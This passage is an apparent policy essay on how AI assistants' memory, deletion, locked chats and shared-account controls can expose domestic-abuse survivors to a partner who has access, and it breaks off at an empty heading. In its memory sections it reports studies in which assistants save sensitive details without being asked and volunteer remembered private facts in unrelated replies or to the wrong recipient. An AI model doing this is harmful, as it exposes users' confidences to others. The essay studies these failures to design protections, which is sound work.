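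> Deleting this chat removes it from the history on every device that uses this account. Memories saved from the chat may remain, as may copies outside it, such as downloads and shared links. I can't see who uses this account or whether anyone has already read the chat. You may be able to check for saved memories under Settings > Personalization > Memory, depending on your settings, but the summary there may be incomplete. OpenAI normally erases its copy within 30 days, but sometimes keeps it longer for legal or security reasons. If someone might notice the chat is gone, or you may need it as a record, it's safer to get advice before deleting it.

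Someone with five minutes alone needs to know where to look, so the reply gives the menu path, with a note that the menu may differ.

Most questions need only part of this answer. If Denise asks whether anyone else can see the chat, the assistant can give the short warning about the device and account, and explain the 30-day rule only if she asks about the company. An assistant that doesn't know how a feature works should say so, because a confident guess could be worse for her than no answer.

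Kahn and Robison quote Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher, who thought it "very reasonable" to expect a chatbot to explain its privacy settings clearly. She also warned that asking a bot does not replace reading the privacy statement. That is sound advice for somebody who has time to compare apps, but a survivor on a borrowed phone is unlikely to have time to read several legal documents. The company is much better placed than the survivor to make sure the chatbot's answer is correct.

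### Ways to make the answers reliable

The company can put a short, dated description of its storage rules in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This takes little effort and would have corrected the answer about temporary chats as soon as OpenAI changed the feature. However, somebody has to keep the description up to date, and it doesn't include a particular user's account settings.

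The model may also answer poorly when it is given correct information. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) examined 368 answers from a system that gave a model the text of privacy policies. Five contained fabricated information, including a claim about external audits that was not in the policy. Another 12 repeated the policies' reassuring, marketing-like language, and 13 were incomplete because the system had loaded only part of the text. These are small shares, but unjustified reassurance could harm a survivor far more than someone comparing payment services.

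**A tool that reads the real settings** would let the assistant check whether Memory is on and whether the current temporary chat is personalised. This would be the best way to answer questions about an individual account. The tool still couldn't identify who was using each signed-in device, and a list of saved memories might miss information held elsewhere. It could also create a new danger if Denise asked only whether Memory was on and the reply listed everything in it, because her plans would be back on the screen. The tool should return only the setting unless she asks for the contents.

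The company can write and check fixed answers to storage questions in advance, and have the product show them whenever someone asks who can read a chat or what deletion does. This prevents the model from making false promises or softening a warning. But the product has to recognise the question, even when the user asks it indirectly or in another language, and the text can go out of date. Fixed text works best for "Can anyone else see this?", because the safest answer is the same in almost every household.

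An assistant should say it has deleted something only after the storage system reports success. It should say exactly what was removed without repeating the deleted information, which would put it back in the log. For example, it could say, "I've deleted one saved memory. The chats that mention it are still in the history." If the deletion fails or is still under way, the assistant should say so.

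A success message from the storage system covers only the records that the system has registered as removed. Saleh and colleagues argue for testing deletion by checking how the assistant behaves afterwards. In the settings where they had recovered secrets, also removing the derived copies stopped the recovery. Blocking the exact words from being saved again did not erase what was already stored. Developers should therefore run such tests before they write the confirmation message, rather than rely on the model to check itself during a conversation with the user.

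Nobody appears to have compared these remedies for storage questions. A company that can introduce only one at first should probably choose fixed text for questions about who can see a chat, because a wrong answer to those puts a survivor in the most immediate danger. Any assistant that can delete memories on request also needs confirmed deletion from the start. The settings tool takes more work, and until it exists the assistant can tell Denise that it can't see her settings and explain where to find them.

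## Keeping disclosures of abuse out of persistent memory

If an assistant never saves a disclosure of abuse to persistent memory, the survivor has one less place to delete it from, and later replies are less likely to repeat it. She needs other protections too, because the conversation may still be in the chat history. But the company can provide this one without her having to find a setting.

### What ChatGPT has saved unprompted

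The best evidence of what an assistant remembers by default comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, who obtained copies of their data under the GDPR, the European data protection law, and shared them with the researchers. The copies contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 users.

Users had asked for only 84 of these entries (4%), and ChatGPT had created the rest without a request. The count of requests comes from a search for words such as "remember" and "save", so it may miss some that users worded differently, but probably too few to change the finding that ChatGPT created most entries unasked.

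Personal data as the GDPR defines it, such as a name, appeared in 28% of the entries, and 7% contained data from the law's special categories, which include health and religion. Health was the most common special category, and 35% of participants had health information saved. About half the entries (52%) had psychological content, meaning what someone wanted, planned, felt or believed.

The psychological entries are probably the most relevant to a survivor. Among them, 73% recorded a desire, 16% an intention and 14% an emotion. Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT tends to save lasting details rather than passing moods. If so, it might not save that Denise was frightened one evening, but it might well save that she wants to rent a flat, and Paul could act on that.

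The shares are rough estimates because the researchers had GPT-4o label the entries. On a sample of 100, its labels for personal data matched the human annotators' 74% of the time. Nearly three-quarters of the participants were men, and the study had no label for abuse, so it can't show how often ChatGPT saves a disclosure of abuse. The GDPR's special categories don't list abuse either. A mention of an injury would count as health information, but a mention that a husband checks the supermarket receipts would not.

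### What providers say about sensitive information

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) said the company was taking steps to steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. Dash and colleagues found a similar statement on OpenAI's help pages in January 2026.

Their figures suggest that ChatGPT did not always follow this rule. By their labels, about 144 entries contained special-category data, but users had requested only 84 entries on any subject, so at least about 60 of the special-category entries would have been unrequested.

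By autumn 2026, OpenAI was telling users that sensitive information "can appear in Memory" if they share it. This doesn't strictly conflict with its 2024 statement, because a model trained to avoid something may still sometimes do it. OpenAI is more candid in the newer statement, but it leaves users to protect their own information, advising them to review their memory settings and use an unpersonalised temporary chat. A survivor who remembers the 2024 statement may expect protection that OpenAI doesn't promise on its current page.

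Claude began excluding sensitive topics from memory by default on 25 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Anthropic says the same update expanded Claude's memory, which had focused on work, to include the people and places in a user's life.

Some information never enters Claude's memory, even if the user asks. Anthropic lists government identity numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status. Leaving out immigration status could help a survivor whose partner threatens to report her to the immigration authorities, but the list doesn't include abuse.

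In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, about a feature that connects Gemini to a user's other Google apps, Woodward (2026) says that Gemini aims to avoid proactive assumptions about sensitive data such as health, but will discuss the data if asked. Google's stated rule therefore covers what Gemini brings up, not what it stores, and on a shared account Paul could be the person asking.

### Five ways to handle a disclosure

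When Denise sends a message, the product's memory system picks out a detail that might be useful later, drafts a short memory and stores it. In a later chat, the product gives stored memories to the model, which may use them in its reply. *PersistBench* (2026) cites evidence that assistants usually load a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation, whatever its subject.

A designer can intervene at any of these stages. The table compares five designs and assumes that Denise's partner can open the account.

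| Design | What the survivor gains | What she loses | What her partner could still infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the memory before the product stores it | Nothing the filter recognises enters memory | She has to explain her situation again in each chat | Whatever the filter missed, and anything in the chat history |
| Ask before saving | She decides what the assistant keeps | She has to decide under pressure, with the question on the screen | That somebody raised a sensitive subject |
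| Store a neutral version | Some continuity, with fewer details | The details that made the memory useful | The general subject, and probably who raised it |
| Store it but never raise it unprompted | Continuity whenever she asks | Control over who else asks | Everything, from the settings or a direct question |
| Keep it within a closed project | Continuity inside the project | Ease of use, because she has to set it up first | The project's name at a glance; everything if he opens it |

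**Blocking** is the only design meant to leave nothing in memory. On ChatGPT, the block would also have to cover past chats, because ChatGPT can draw on them without saving a separate memory. Otherwise, ChatGPT could use Denise's conversation about custody in a reply to Paul even if her saved memories were empty.

The block should also be silent. Writing "I won't remember this because it concerns abuse" would add a conspicuous label to the log. Claude shows a notice the first time it declines to save a memory because of a sensitive topic. That notice is useful to most users, but it could draw the attention of someone beside Denise. The company can explain the general rule in the settings, and the assistant can explain it if she asks.

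**Asking first** gives the user the most direct control, but the request comes at a bad time. A prompt such as "Save this about your relationship?" would appear just after Denise has described the night Paul took her phone. She would have to work out who can open the memory list while also dealing with the answer to her question. ChatGPT has notified users of new memories since September 2024, but only after it has updated its memory.

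Claude's setting for sensitive topics creates another problem because it applies to the whole account. Anthropic gives the example of a user who turns it on so that Claude considers a gluten allergy when suggesting recipes. Paul could turn it on for the same reason. Claude might then save what Denise says about an injury, although Paul never meant to monitor her and she never agreed to have it saved. Claude shows a notice whenever it saves something sensitive, but by then the memory exists. If either of them turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has saved.

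A neutral version replaces a revealing memory with a vaguer one. "Wants a two-bedroom flat near the school by the end of the month" might become "interested in local rents". This hides the date and place, which matter most to Denise's safety, but Paul would still learn that someone in the house has been looking at rents.

Dash and colleagues tested a related tool that makes a question less personal before the user sends it. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a question about strategies for quitting. In a test with about 36 questions, GPT-4o judged nearly all the rewritten ones less revealing, and human annotators thought that about nine in ten still produced useful answers. Rewriting questions before they are sent would make the chat history less revealing, as well as the memory.

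But this approach mainly hides who is asking, which Paul can probably guess already. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes an earlier study by Tran and colleagues, in which safeguards such as anonymisation affected 300 ChatGPT users' views on whether sharing was appropriate more than the recipient's trustworthiness did. That makes sense for a company's database, but in a home with two adults, removing the name from a memory about leaving a husband does very little to hide whose it is.

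A better neutral memory would record how to reply but not why. "Prefers general answers that don't refer to earlier chats" could have many explanations. This entry gives Denise some protection in later conversations, though not the benefit of having her story remembered.

### Storing a disclosure but never raising it

An assistant could keep what Denise said and mention it only when the user brings it up. Without such a rule, models often bring up sensitive history unprompted. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes asking ChatGPT for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume. The picture included a sign with the name of his town, partly because he had mentioned the town in earlier chats. This was a nuisance for Willison, but a picture that named the area where a survivor hoped to live could be dangerous.

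*HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this behaviour with 2,400 everyday requests from fictional people whose histories contained a sensitive disclosure. In one, the user wanted ideas for a quiet Saturday that would help them feel like themselves again. An appropriate reply used their interest in painting and cycling, while an inappropriate one brought up their support group and suggested reconnecting with the LGBTQ community.

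The researchers scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how much it used earlier information that the user neither included in the request nor asked for. Without memory, four models averaged between 0.0 and 0.3. With access to the history, GPT-5.4-mini averaged between 8.9 and 26.6, depending on the memory system, and the other three models averaged between 51.3 and 83.0.

Adding one sentence to the instructions calling for restraint brought all four models back to between 0.0 and 0.3. This was tested on one memory system, but it is a simple fix for replies that accidentally reveal a disclosure. Any assistant with memory should have such a rule, however it handles storage.

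The rule offers much less protection against a partner who asks the model to use earlier context. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues added a general invitation to do so. All four models then used the sensitive memory more, and on average they also brought in more of the surrounding history than the request called for. If Paul told ChatGPT to use what it knew about the family's plans, he would be giving the kind of permission the rule allows.

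*HUSH-Bench* also suggests that blocking a single item may not be enough. Three memory systems gave the model the tracked disclosure in only 23% to 30% of cases, yet the scores stayed high even when it was missing. Related entries and summaries could still reveal sensitive history. The test covered only ten fictional people and single replies in English, and it counted only visible uses of memory, so it can't show how often this happens to real users.

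Other research has tested whether models share remembered facts with the wrong recipient. A 2025 test called CIMemories gives a model a person's stored details and a task, such as writing an email to a landlord, and labels which details would be inappropriate to include. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites the CIMemories finding that leading models shared inappropriate details at rates of up to 69%. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that training a model to be more helpful can make this worse, because it may learn to share whatever it remembers without being asked. If Denise asked for a short email to a letting agent, a model trained this way might include her reason for leaving.

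### Keeping it within a project

A project is a group of chats with its own instructions and files. In ChatGPT, a user can give a project its own memory. Chats in that project can then refer to each other, but they can't refer to chats outside it, and outside chats can't refer to them. OpenAI released this option in August 2025. Claude keeps a separate memory for every project.

This would stop Denise's questions about custody from influencing the answer to Paul's question about Saturday. She could also continue an earlier conversation without explaining everything again. But closing a project only keeps its contents out of other chats. Paul could still open it from the list and find the whole story in one place. With a dull name, the project might go unnoticed at a quick glance, but probably not by someone who reads the account every evening.

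A project suits a survivor who has her own account on a safer device and wants to keep these conversations out of replies that a friend or colleague might see. It is a poor choice on a shared household tablet because it would gather her scattered questions in one place.

### Why filters leak

A design that blocks disclosures depends on a filter to recognise them. If a filter catches 90% of disclosures and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it catches ten in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which leaves about a 65% chance that at least one enters memory. In general, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − pⁿ, where p is the share of disclosures the filter catches and n is the number of disclosures.

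| Share of disclosures the filter catches | Chance that at least one of ten enters memory |
|---|---|
| 90% | 65% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

Ten disclosures is not many for someone who uses an assistant over several weeks. At 25 disclosures, the chance of at least one leak with the 99% filter rises to about 22%, so a filter that is highly accurate per message can still protect a person poorly.

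A filter's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If it misses one question about rents, it will probably miss the next one too. For the same 90% catch rate, a survivor is therefore more likely to have no disclosures in memory than the calculation suggests, but one who has any there is likely to have several. In the extreme case, nine survivors in ten would have no disclosures in memory and the tenth would have all of hers there. A company that reports only the average catch rate would hide this difference.

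Indirect facts are even harder to catch. Denise might look for a small flat near a new school, ask how much deposit a landlord wants, and check the buses from that area to her job. None of these mentions abuse, so a filter trained on words such as "afraid" and "hit" would let all three into memory, but anyone who read them together could infer that she plans to move.

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants combine facts from separate chats. In each of its 288 fictional cases, several chats together revealed something sensitive that no single chat did. In one case, a chat explained that a code name stood for a scheme to repay rent arrears at a particular centre. Other chats linked the user to the code name and gave the date of the next payment. The user later asked only for a message to a letting office about changing a payment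 date, and the researchers checked whether the reply also revealed that the user was in the arrears scheme.

Across six memory systems, between 5.9% and 13.9% of cases ended in full disclosure, meaning that at least two of three replies stated the whole secret. When the model received the complete chats instead of stored memories, the figure was 22.9%, so the memory systems lost or separated some of the clues. These results came from a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. AI models graded the replies, and people hadn't yet checked them systematically. A filter could have examined every chat separately and found nothing to block.

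The same paper compared ways to reduce the problem, using two of the memory systems, A-Mem and MemGPT:

- The model already had a short instruction not to volunteer private facts. A stronger one cut disclosure on MemGPT from 11.1% to 5.9% but barely changed it on A-Mem. This is much less effective than the one-sentence rule in *HUSH-Bench*, probably because a model can more easily hold back a stated secret than notice that harmless facts add up to one.
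- Masking personal details ended full disclosure on both systems, but the share of tasks the model completed on A-Mem fell from about 20% to 5%.
- Removing the names and labels that connected one record to another cut disclosure to 5.6% on A-Mem and 1.4% on MemGPT. The model also refused more requests.
- A second model that checked each reply before release nearly eliminated disclosure, and the share of completed tasks rose.

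The last result looks the most promising, but it may not carry over to a shared account. The checking model had information about what the task allowed the reply to reveal. ChatGPT has no information about whether Denise or Paul is reading, so a check that allows a reply meant for Denise would also allow it when Paul is reading.

If an assistant remembered that Denise had described abuse, it could treat more indirect facts as sensitive, such as her asking about rents. But that memory would itself be a stored disclosure, and Paul might discover it by noticing that the assistant had stopped remembering anything about housing.

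Applying the same rule to every user would avoid this problem. By default, an assistant could leave out of memory anything that describes abuse, along with any plan to move home, any question about separation or custody, and any money set aside for either. Denise's account would then have no flag that singled her out. People who are house-hunting and not afraid of anyone would have to repeat their budget unless they asked the assistant to keep it, but this inconvenience is small compared with the harm the same memory could cause Denise.

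### The case for remembering

Keeping abuse out of memory also has drawbacks for survivors. Someone who has to describe the same incident in every new chat may find it painful, or may shorten the story until the assistant misses something important. Anthropic offers its sensitive-topics setting to people who are tired of repeating themselves, which could include survivors. Many survivors have already left the abuser, use an account nobody else can open, and want help over several months with a court case or a new budget.

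Memory could also make the advice safer. Advocates generally warn against joint counselling with an abusive partner, because a survivor may not be able to speak freely and may face retaliation afterwards. If Denise asks in a new chat how to stop arguing so much with her husband, an assistant with no memory of her earlier chats might suggest seeing a couples' counsellor, telling him how she feels about money, or changing a password he knows.

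This is the strongest argument for remembering, but it assumes that memory is reliable. Jarin and colleagues found traces of only 31% of the facts they had given Claude, and 81% of those they had given ChatGPT. An assistant could remember that Denise likes short answers but lose the fact that makes joint counselling unsafe. She might also stop mentioning the abuse because she thinks the assistant has saved it.

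Long-term memories can also distort advice. *PersistBench* warns that they can make an assistant too ready to agree with the user. Survivors sometimes blame themselves, especially early on. If the assistant saved "believes she provokes the arguments" in the first week, later replies might build on that belief long after she had begun to question it.

An assistant can provide much of the safety benefit without memory. It can tell anyone who asks about joint counselling that this isn't recommended if either partner is afraid of the other. Before suggesting a password change, it can mention that the change may alert a partner. Most users will read a sentence they don't need, but the warnings will also reach survivors who have never told the assistant about the abuse and whom memory therefore couldn't help.

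Repeating the story is harder to avoid. A survivor with a safer device could keep a short summary there and paste it into a temporary chat when she needs it. Denise doesn't have one. Explaining again is unpleasant for her, but a record of the abuse stored in Paul's ChatGPT would be worse.

### What hotlines already do

Domestic violence hotlines have faced the same choice between continuity and keeping fewer records. NNEDV says services can set up online chats so that the history disappears as soon as the conversation ends. It advises them to turn off any option to save or copy messages, to choose a platform that doesn't store the content, and to keep chat data out of their client databases. Hotlines accept that a survivor who comes back may have to explain her situation again.

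NNEDV warns hotlines that a username and password don't prove that the person in the chat is the survivor, since an abuser may have guessed or discovered them. For continuing contact, it suggests that the advocate and the survivor agree on a code word and change it regularly. An assistant with memory, by contrast, draws on what earlier users said when it responds to anyone who signs in to the account. A code word for an assistant would help only if nobody had watched the survivor type it.

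The comparison is limited because an advocate can remember a caller without writing anything down, and a survivor can choose to stay in touch with one advocate for months, but an assistant can't offer that continuity without keeping records. Erasing the whole chat by default would also be drastic, because it could destroy the only record of an incident. Keeping a disclosure out of memory is more modest, since the survivor can still choose to keep or delete the chat.

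American phone rules offer a second precedent. The Safe Connections Act of 2022, which lets survivors leave a shared phone plan, directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider keeping hotline calls out of the records that customers see. In November 2023 the commission adopted a rule that requires phone companies to omit calls and texts to listed hotlines from those records, while keeping their own internal records of them. The rule doesn't cover Denise, who is in Britain. Even in the United States, a call to a local service that isn't on the list may still appear, and a survivor should ask an advocate whether her phone company follows the rule yet.

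An assistant could copy two features of the rule. The rule applies to every customer, so nobody has to request it or explain why, and there is no request for a partner to find. It also separates what the company keeps from what the account holder can see, which protects the caller from the person who pays the bill.

An assistant shouldn't copy the phone-record approach too literally by hiding a memory from the settings while still using it. Unlike a hidden phone record, a hidden memory could appear in the next reply, and Denise would have no way to find or delete it. An assistant's exclusion will also always be less complete than one based on a list of hotline numbers, because people describe abuse in countless ways.

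### Letting a survivor choose to be remembered

The best available policy is for the assistant to save a sensitive fact only when the user explicitly asks it to save that fact. Paul can then have his gluten allergy remembered without exposing Denise, whereas an account-wide switch lets whoever turns it on decide for everybody. OpenAI described almost this rule in 2024, but the figures from Dash and colleagues suggest that the hard part is making a product follow it.

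The assistant shouldn't offer this option during a conversation about abuse. A survivor in distress may agree to anything that sounds helpful, and the offer would show a reader that the conversation was about abuse. Explaining the option in the settings and acting on it when she asks is enough.

Never storing disclosures of abuse, as Anthropic does with immigration status, would be simpler and would prevent Paul from overriding the default. But it would also take the choice away from survivors who have left and want the assistant to remember the abuse between conversations. An item-by-item rule is a reasonable compromise, though Paul could still ask the assistant to remember something about Denise, and it could not tell that the request came from him. The harm would be limited because he could only add what he already knew.

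If Denise gets an account that Paul has never used, she could ask the assistant to remember that joint counselling is unsafe for her. On the kitchen tablet, the same request would save this to a list Paul can open. Before saving it, the assistant should tell her that anyone who uses the account can read the list, and ask whether she still wants it there.

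## Product controls for shared devices and accounts

ChatGPT can't tell whether Denise or Paul is typing, so even a good rule about memory gives Denise limited protection when she uses Paul's account. A provider can also build controls that separate two people's conversations or hide a conversation from whoever picks up the tablet. The entries in this table are inferences from how each control works and assume that nobody has installed monitoring software.

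| Control | Partner glances at the screen | Partner picks up an unlocked shared device | Partner can open the account | What the control itself reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts or profiles | Keeps her titles off his screen | Helps only if switching requires a code | Helps if he can't open hers | A second name in the menu |
| Locked chats | Hides the title and text | Helps unless he knows the PIN or his fingerprint works | The same, but he may be able to delete the chats | A section that asks for a PIN |
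| Automatic deletion | No help until the chat expires | Removes expired chats | The same, but he can change the setting | A short history |
| Neutral chat titles | Hides the subject in the list | Little help, as he can open the chat | Little help | Nothing, if everyone has them |
| Hidden notification previews | Keeps text off the locked screen | No help | No help | Blank notifications where there used to be text |
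| List of signed-in devices, with remote sign-out | No help | No help | Ends his session until he signs in again | Her devices and rough location |
| Use without an account | No help while the chat is open | Keeps the chat out of the history | Keeps the chat out of the account | Possibly a visit in the browser history |

None of these controls stops monitoring software, and if Paul makes Denise open the account in front of him, he can demand the PIN too.

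### What happens when Denise locks a chat

OpenAI began rolling out locked chats to ChatGPT users on 20 October 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). To lock a conversation, a user opens the three-dot menu, selects "Lock chat" and, if the account has no PIN yet, sets a four-digit one. The conversation then disappears from the regular history, pinned chats and search results. Archiving hides less, because archived conversations still appear in searches, according to OpenAI's *How do I search my chat history in ChatGPT*.

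NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Gets Locked Chats To Keep Private Conversations Away From Prying Eyes* says a locked conversation moves to a section called "Locked chats", under Projects. If Paul opens that section and ChatGPT asks for a PIN he didn't set, he will know that somebody at home has hidden something. He may even see the conversation's title first. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Locked Chats feature sounds great for privacy* warns that other devices can show the title until they refresh, and that the conversation can stay open in the browser tab where Denise locked it.

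The PIN belongs to the account, so Denise and Paul would share it. If Paul had already set one, he could open anything Denise locked. If she set it, he could try to guess it from the children's birthdays. The web and desktop apps accept only the PIN, but supported phones can also accept a face, a fingerprint or the phone's usual unlock method. On a phone with both partners' fingerprints, either of them might be able to open the locked chats.

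A partner who can't read the locked chats may still be able to delete them. Resetting a forgotten PIN deletes every locked chat, the protected files and anything ChatGPT remembered only inside those chats. OpenAI's support staff can't recover them, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT now lets you lock sensitive chats behind a PIN*. Paul could presumably reset the PIN, since it is his account. The deletion stops him from using a new PIN to read the chats, but Denise shouldn't keep her only record of an incident there.

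Locking a chat does not delete memories already saved from it, so Paul could still read the one about the two-bedroom flat. Messages Denise sends after locking the chat stay out of regular memory, although locked chats share a separate memory. She would therefore do better to start with a harmless question and lock the chat before asking about flats.

Entering the PIN opens the locked chats temporarily, and TechRadar advises users to select "Lock again" when they finish. Permanently unlocking a chat is riskier because, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT may then use the full conversation for regular memory if the account's settings allow it. That would include anything Denise wrote while the chat was locked, so her maximum rent could appear in a reply to Paul months later.

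Users can't lock temporary chats, and they can lock an archived chat only after returning it to the main list.

Engadget reports that OpenAI designed the lock mainly with strangers in public places and people borrowing a phone in mind. It could work well for a survivor who has her own account and a partner who occasionally borrows her phone, because she can keep a dated record without its title showing in the sidebar. On Paul's account, an unpersonalised temporary chat is safer because it doesn't leave a PIN for him to ask about. Locking a chat doesn't encrypt it end to end or change how long OpenAI keeps it, so it doesn't protect the chat from a court order.

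### Locks in WhatsApp, and a lock for the whole app

WhatsApp introduced a similar lock in 2023. SlashGear's *WhatsApp Now Lets You Lock Chats Behind Passwords Or Biometrics* describes how the lock moved chats to a private folder and kept their notifications off the home screen. The original version opened with the phone's own passcode, and SlashGear noted that friends or relatives might know it. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, said it would add custom passwords.

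ChatGPT's separate PIN avoids this weakness on a computer, but the weakness remains on phones, where the phone's unlock method can open locked chats. WhatsApp users also had to lock a chat separately on each phone. ChatGPT's lock applies across the account, which is better for a survivor whose partner reads her chats on a second device.

Neither lock covers the whole app. In *App Lock / PIN Lock for ChatGPT web and desktop*, a request on OpenAI's community forum, a user pointed out that anyone with an open session could ask ChatGPT about its memories or recent topics. Locked chats don't prevent this, because the rest of the account still works. Locking the whole app would help on a survivor's own phone. On the kitchen tablet, it would also stop the children from asking for homework help, and Paul would want to know why the app was locked.

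### Separate accounts and lists of signed-in devices

If every adult in a household has their own account, Denise's questions about custody can't affect ChatGPT's replies to Paul. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI began letting people stay signed in to two accounts in its phone apps and switch between them. Each account has its own chats, memory and settings.

An account switcher is convenient for couples who trust each other, but adding a secret account to it on a shared phone would be a mistake. An abusive partner could find the account in the settings and open it without a password. Profiles on a shared assistant would have the same problem unless each one required its own code. Even then, the person who manages the household account shouldn't be able to reset another adult's code and read their chats.

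A list of signed-in devices can help a survivor find out whether her partner is using her account. OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* explains that the list may show each device or browser, its approximate location and when someone signed in. She can sign out one device or all of them. Signing out everywhere can take up to 30 minutes and includes the device she is using, and a partner who knows the password can sign back in.

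The list doesn't show connected apps or recently ended sessions, so someone else may have been in the account even if every listed device is familiar. An unfamiliar device is still a useful warning. Claude's list also shows when each session was last used, according to Anthropic's *Managing your active sessions*, which could show a survivor that her partner's old laptop still opens her chats.

On a shared account, the same list can help the abusive partner. If Denise signs in to Paul's account from another parent's phone, he may see an unfamiliar device and a rough location. Signing out should remove the device from the list, but since September 2026 ChatGPT has also kept a security history that records the time, location and device of sign-ins and sign-outs. A survivor who has moved out shouldn't sign in to the old household account from her new home, even to delete something, before discussing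 it with an advocate.

### Titles, notifications and automatic deletion

*AI's Next Safety Test*, by the Australian think tank Per Capita, describes someone asking ChatGPT how to leave safely and then finding the exchange visible in the sidebar. Temporary chats let users opt out of automatic storage of sensitive conversations, so the paper goes too far in saying they have no way to do so. But a user has to know about temporary chats and choose one before she starts typing.

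Neutral titles would protect people who don't know about temporary chats. An assistant could call a conversation "Tuesday afternoon" instead of "Moving out with children". It should do this for every user and for broad groups of subjects, such as housing, health, money and law, because neutral titles used only for conversations about abuse would reveal the subject. Someone else using the account could still search for "custody", but they would be less likely to notice the conversation while looking for a recipe.

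ChatGPT's home page can also reveal what a user has discussed before anyone looks at the sidebar. Since August 2026, eligible paying users have seen suggestions there based on their conversation history and connected tools. Even if an assistant kept "two-bedroom flats" out of its chat titles, a home page suggestion such as "Continue planning your move" would still reveal Denise's plans.

Content from a live voice conversation with ChatGPT can now appear on an iPhone's locked screen. In late October, OpenAI also began a test in which some paying users in the United States receive text messages from "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. A dot can text its user without being asked, so hiding ChatGPT's own notifications may not be enough if the messaging app still shows previews. A safer default would be to leave the subject out of any message that might appear on a locked screen.

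Automatic deletion works too slowly for most survivors. Gemini's usual 18-month limit would leave Denise's four weeks of questions untouched. A one-day limit would help, but if it covered the whole account, it would delete Paul's chats too and might destroy her record of an incident. A timer for a single conversation would be better. The assistant should explain that the timer won't remove copies and that Paul may read the conversation before it is deleted.

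### Using ChatGPT without an account

According to OpenAI's help pages, people can try ChatGPT before creating an account. If Denise does this in a private browser window, the conversation should not be saved in Paul's account history or the tablet's browsing history, and she avoids signing in to his account again. Where available, this is her best option on the tablet, provided she checks that she is signed out and closes the window before he comes in.

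She can no longer return to the conversation later or continue it on another device. OpenAI may still keep a copy. Where available, she can also call or message ChatGPT's phone number without opening Paul's account, but the contact could appear on the family phone bill.

A chatbot made for survivors, such as Ruth, can avoid some of these problems because it doesn't have to help the rest of the household with things like recipes and essays. It therefore doesn't need saved chats or memory to support those requests. If such a service kept no account and cleared the conversation when it ended, a partner couldn't sign in later and read it.

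Without a saved chat, the survivor couldn't go back to find a telephone number or use the conversation as a record for court. Optional accounts would solve this for someone with a safer device, but a partner could look for the account. Advocates should check a specialist chatbot as they would ChatGPT, because a service for survivors can still keep a full transcript. They should check whether it asks for an email address, whether a closed conversation reopens, and what its delete button removes.

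### When a control helps the abusive partner

In *Privacy Threats in Intimate Relationships*, Levy and Schneier (2020) call threats from partners, relatives, friends and carers *intimate threats*. They argue that many otherwise effective protections fail against these people, partly because they can coerce the user. For example, a PIN doesn't keep out an abusive partner who can refuse to let the user leave the kitchen until she enters it.

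Security features designed for other threats can help or harm a survivor depending on who owns the account. ChatGPT's Advanced Account Security adds stricter sign-in requirements. OpenAI says it offers the feature to people such as journalists, elected officials and political dissidents, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about ChatGPT’s new Advanced Account Security features*. It could help a survivor protect her own account from a partner who guesses passwords, but a partner who owns the account could use it to tighten his control.

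A partner with account access can also change the advice a survivor receives. 7info, a Russian news site, relays a Telegram channel's story about Olga, a woman in St Petersburg who used ChatGPT to work out whether her boyfriend was manipulating her during arguments. He secretly changed her custom instructions so that ChatGPT would always give more arguments for the man's side. When she found out, he called it a joke. The story is unverified, but changing the instructions this way would take only a few minutes in an open account.

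A notice about changed instructions might have warned Olga sooner, but Paul could learn from a similar notice on his account that Denise had turned off memory. An assistant can't distinguish these situations, so it should limit what each notice covers. An email about a new password or an unfamiliar sign-in protects many people from theft, and removing it would harm survivors who have their own accounts. Emails about locking a chat, deleting a memory or starting a temporary chat are harder to justify, because they rarely stop a thief and could expose a survivor. For custom instructions, the assistant could show the current text when a user opens the settings, without recording who changed it.

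OpenAI's parental controls let a parent manage some memory settings on a linked teenager's ChatGPT account, and they include safety notifications. If a child writes about violence at home, a notification could go to the parent the child is afraid of. An abusive partner might also try to link an adult's account as a teenager's. Providers should check for this and let an adult end the link without the other person's permission.

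Employers may be able to read locked chats too. Locked chats in Enterprise and Edu workspaces remain in the message logs available to the organisation, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). A survivor whose partner runs the company she works for shouldn't rely on a lock in her work account.

### Designing for people who share an account

NNEDV's *For Technologists* tells companies that survivors are "not a niche population", and that people can misuse a product but also use it strategically to stay safe. The best protections are therefore those every user gets automatically, and neutral chat titles could be one of them.

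If a control has to be optional, turning it on should change the screen as little as possible. OpenAI could show the "Locked chats" section in every account and ask for a PIN even if nobody has set one, so Paul couldn't tell from the request whether a PIN had been set. A second PIN that opened an empty section might help a user who is forced to unlock it, but Freed and colleagues couldn't tell whether abusers would suspect such a system. A provider should therefore test the idea with survivors and advocates before offering it.

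Resetting the PIN also needs a safer design. OpenAI could keep the locked chats inaccessible for a week instead of deleting them immediately, and let anyone with the old PIN restore them. Paul still couldn't read them, and Denise would have time to save her record of the night he took her phone. But the delay could hurt her if she needed the chats gone at once, so people who know the PIN should still be able to delete a locked chat immediately.

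## Testing an assistant against a partner who has access

An assistant's privacy controls can all work as designed and still leave a user exposed to an abusive partner who has access to their account. An engineer who checks that a deleted chat disappears may not think to check whether a saved memory or an email remains. A company can look for such gaps by giving a test account to someone who plays the partner and seeing what they learn.

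### Methods to build on

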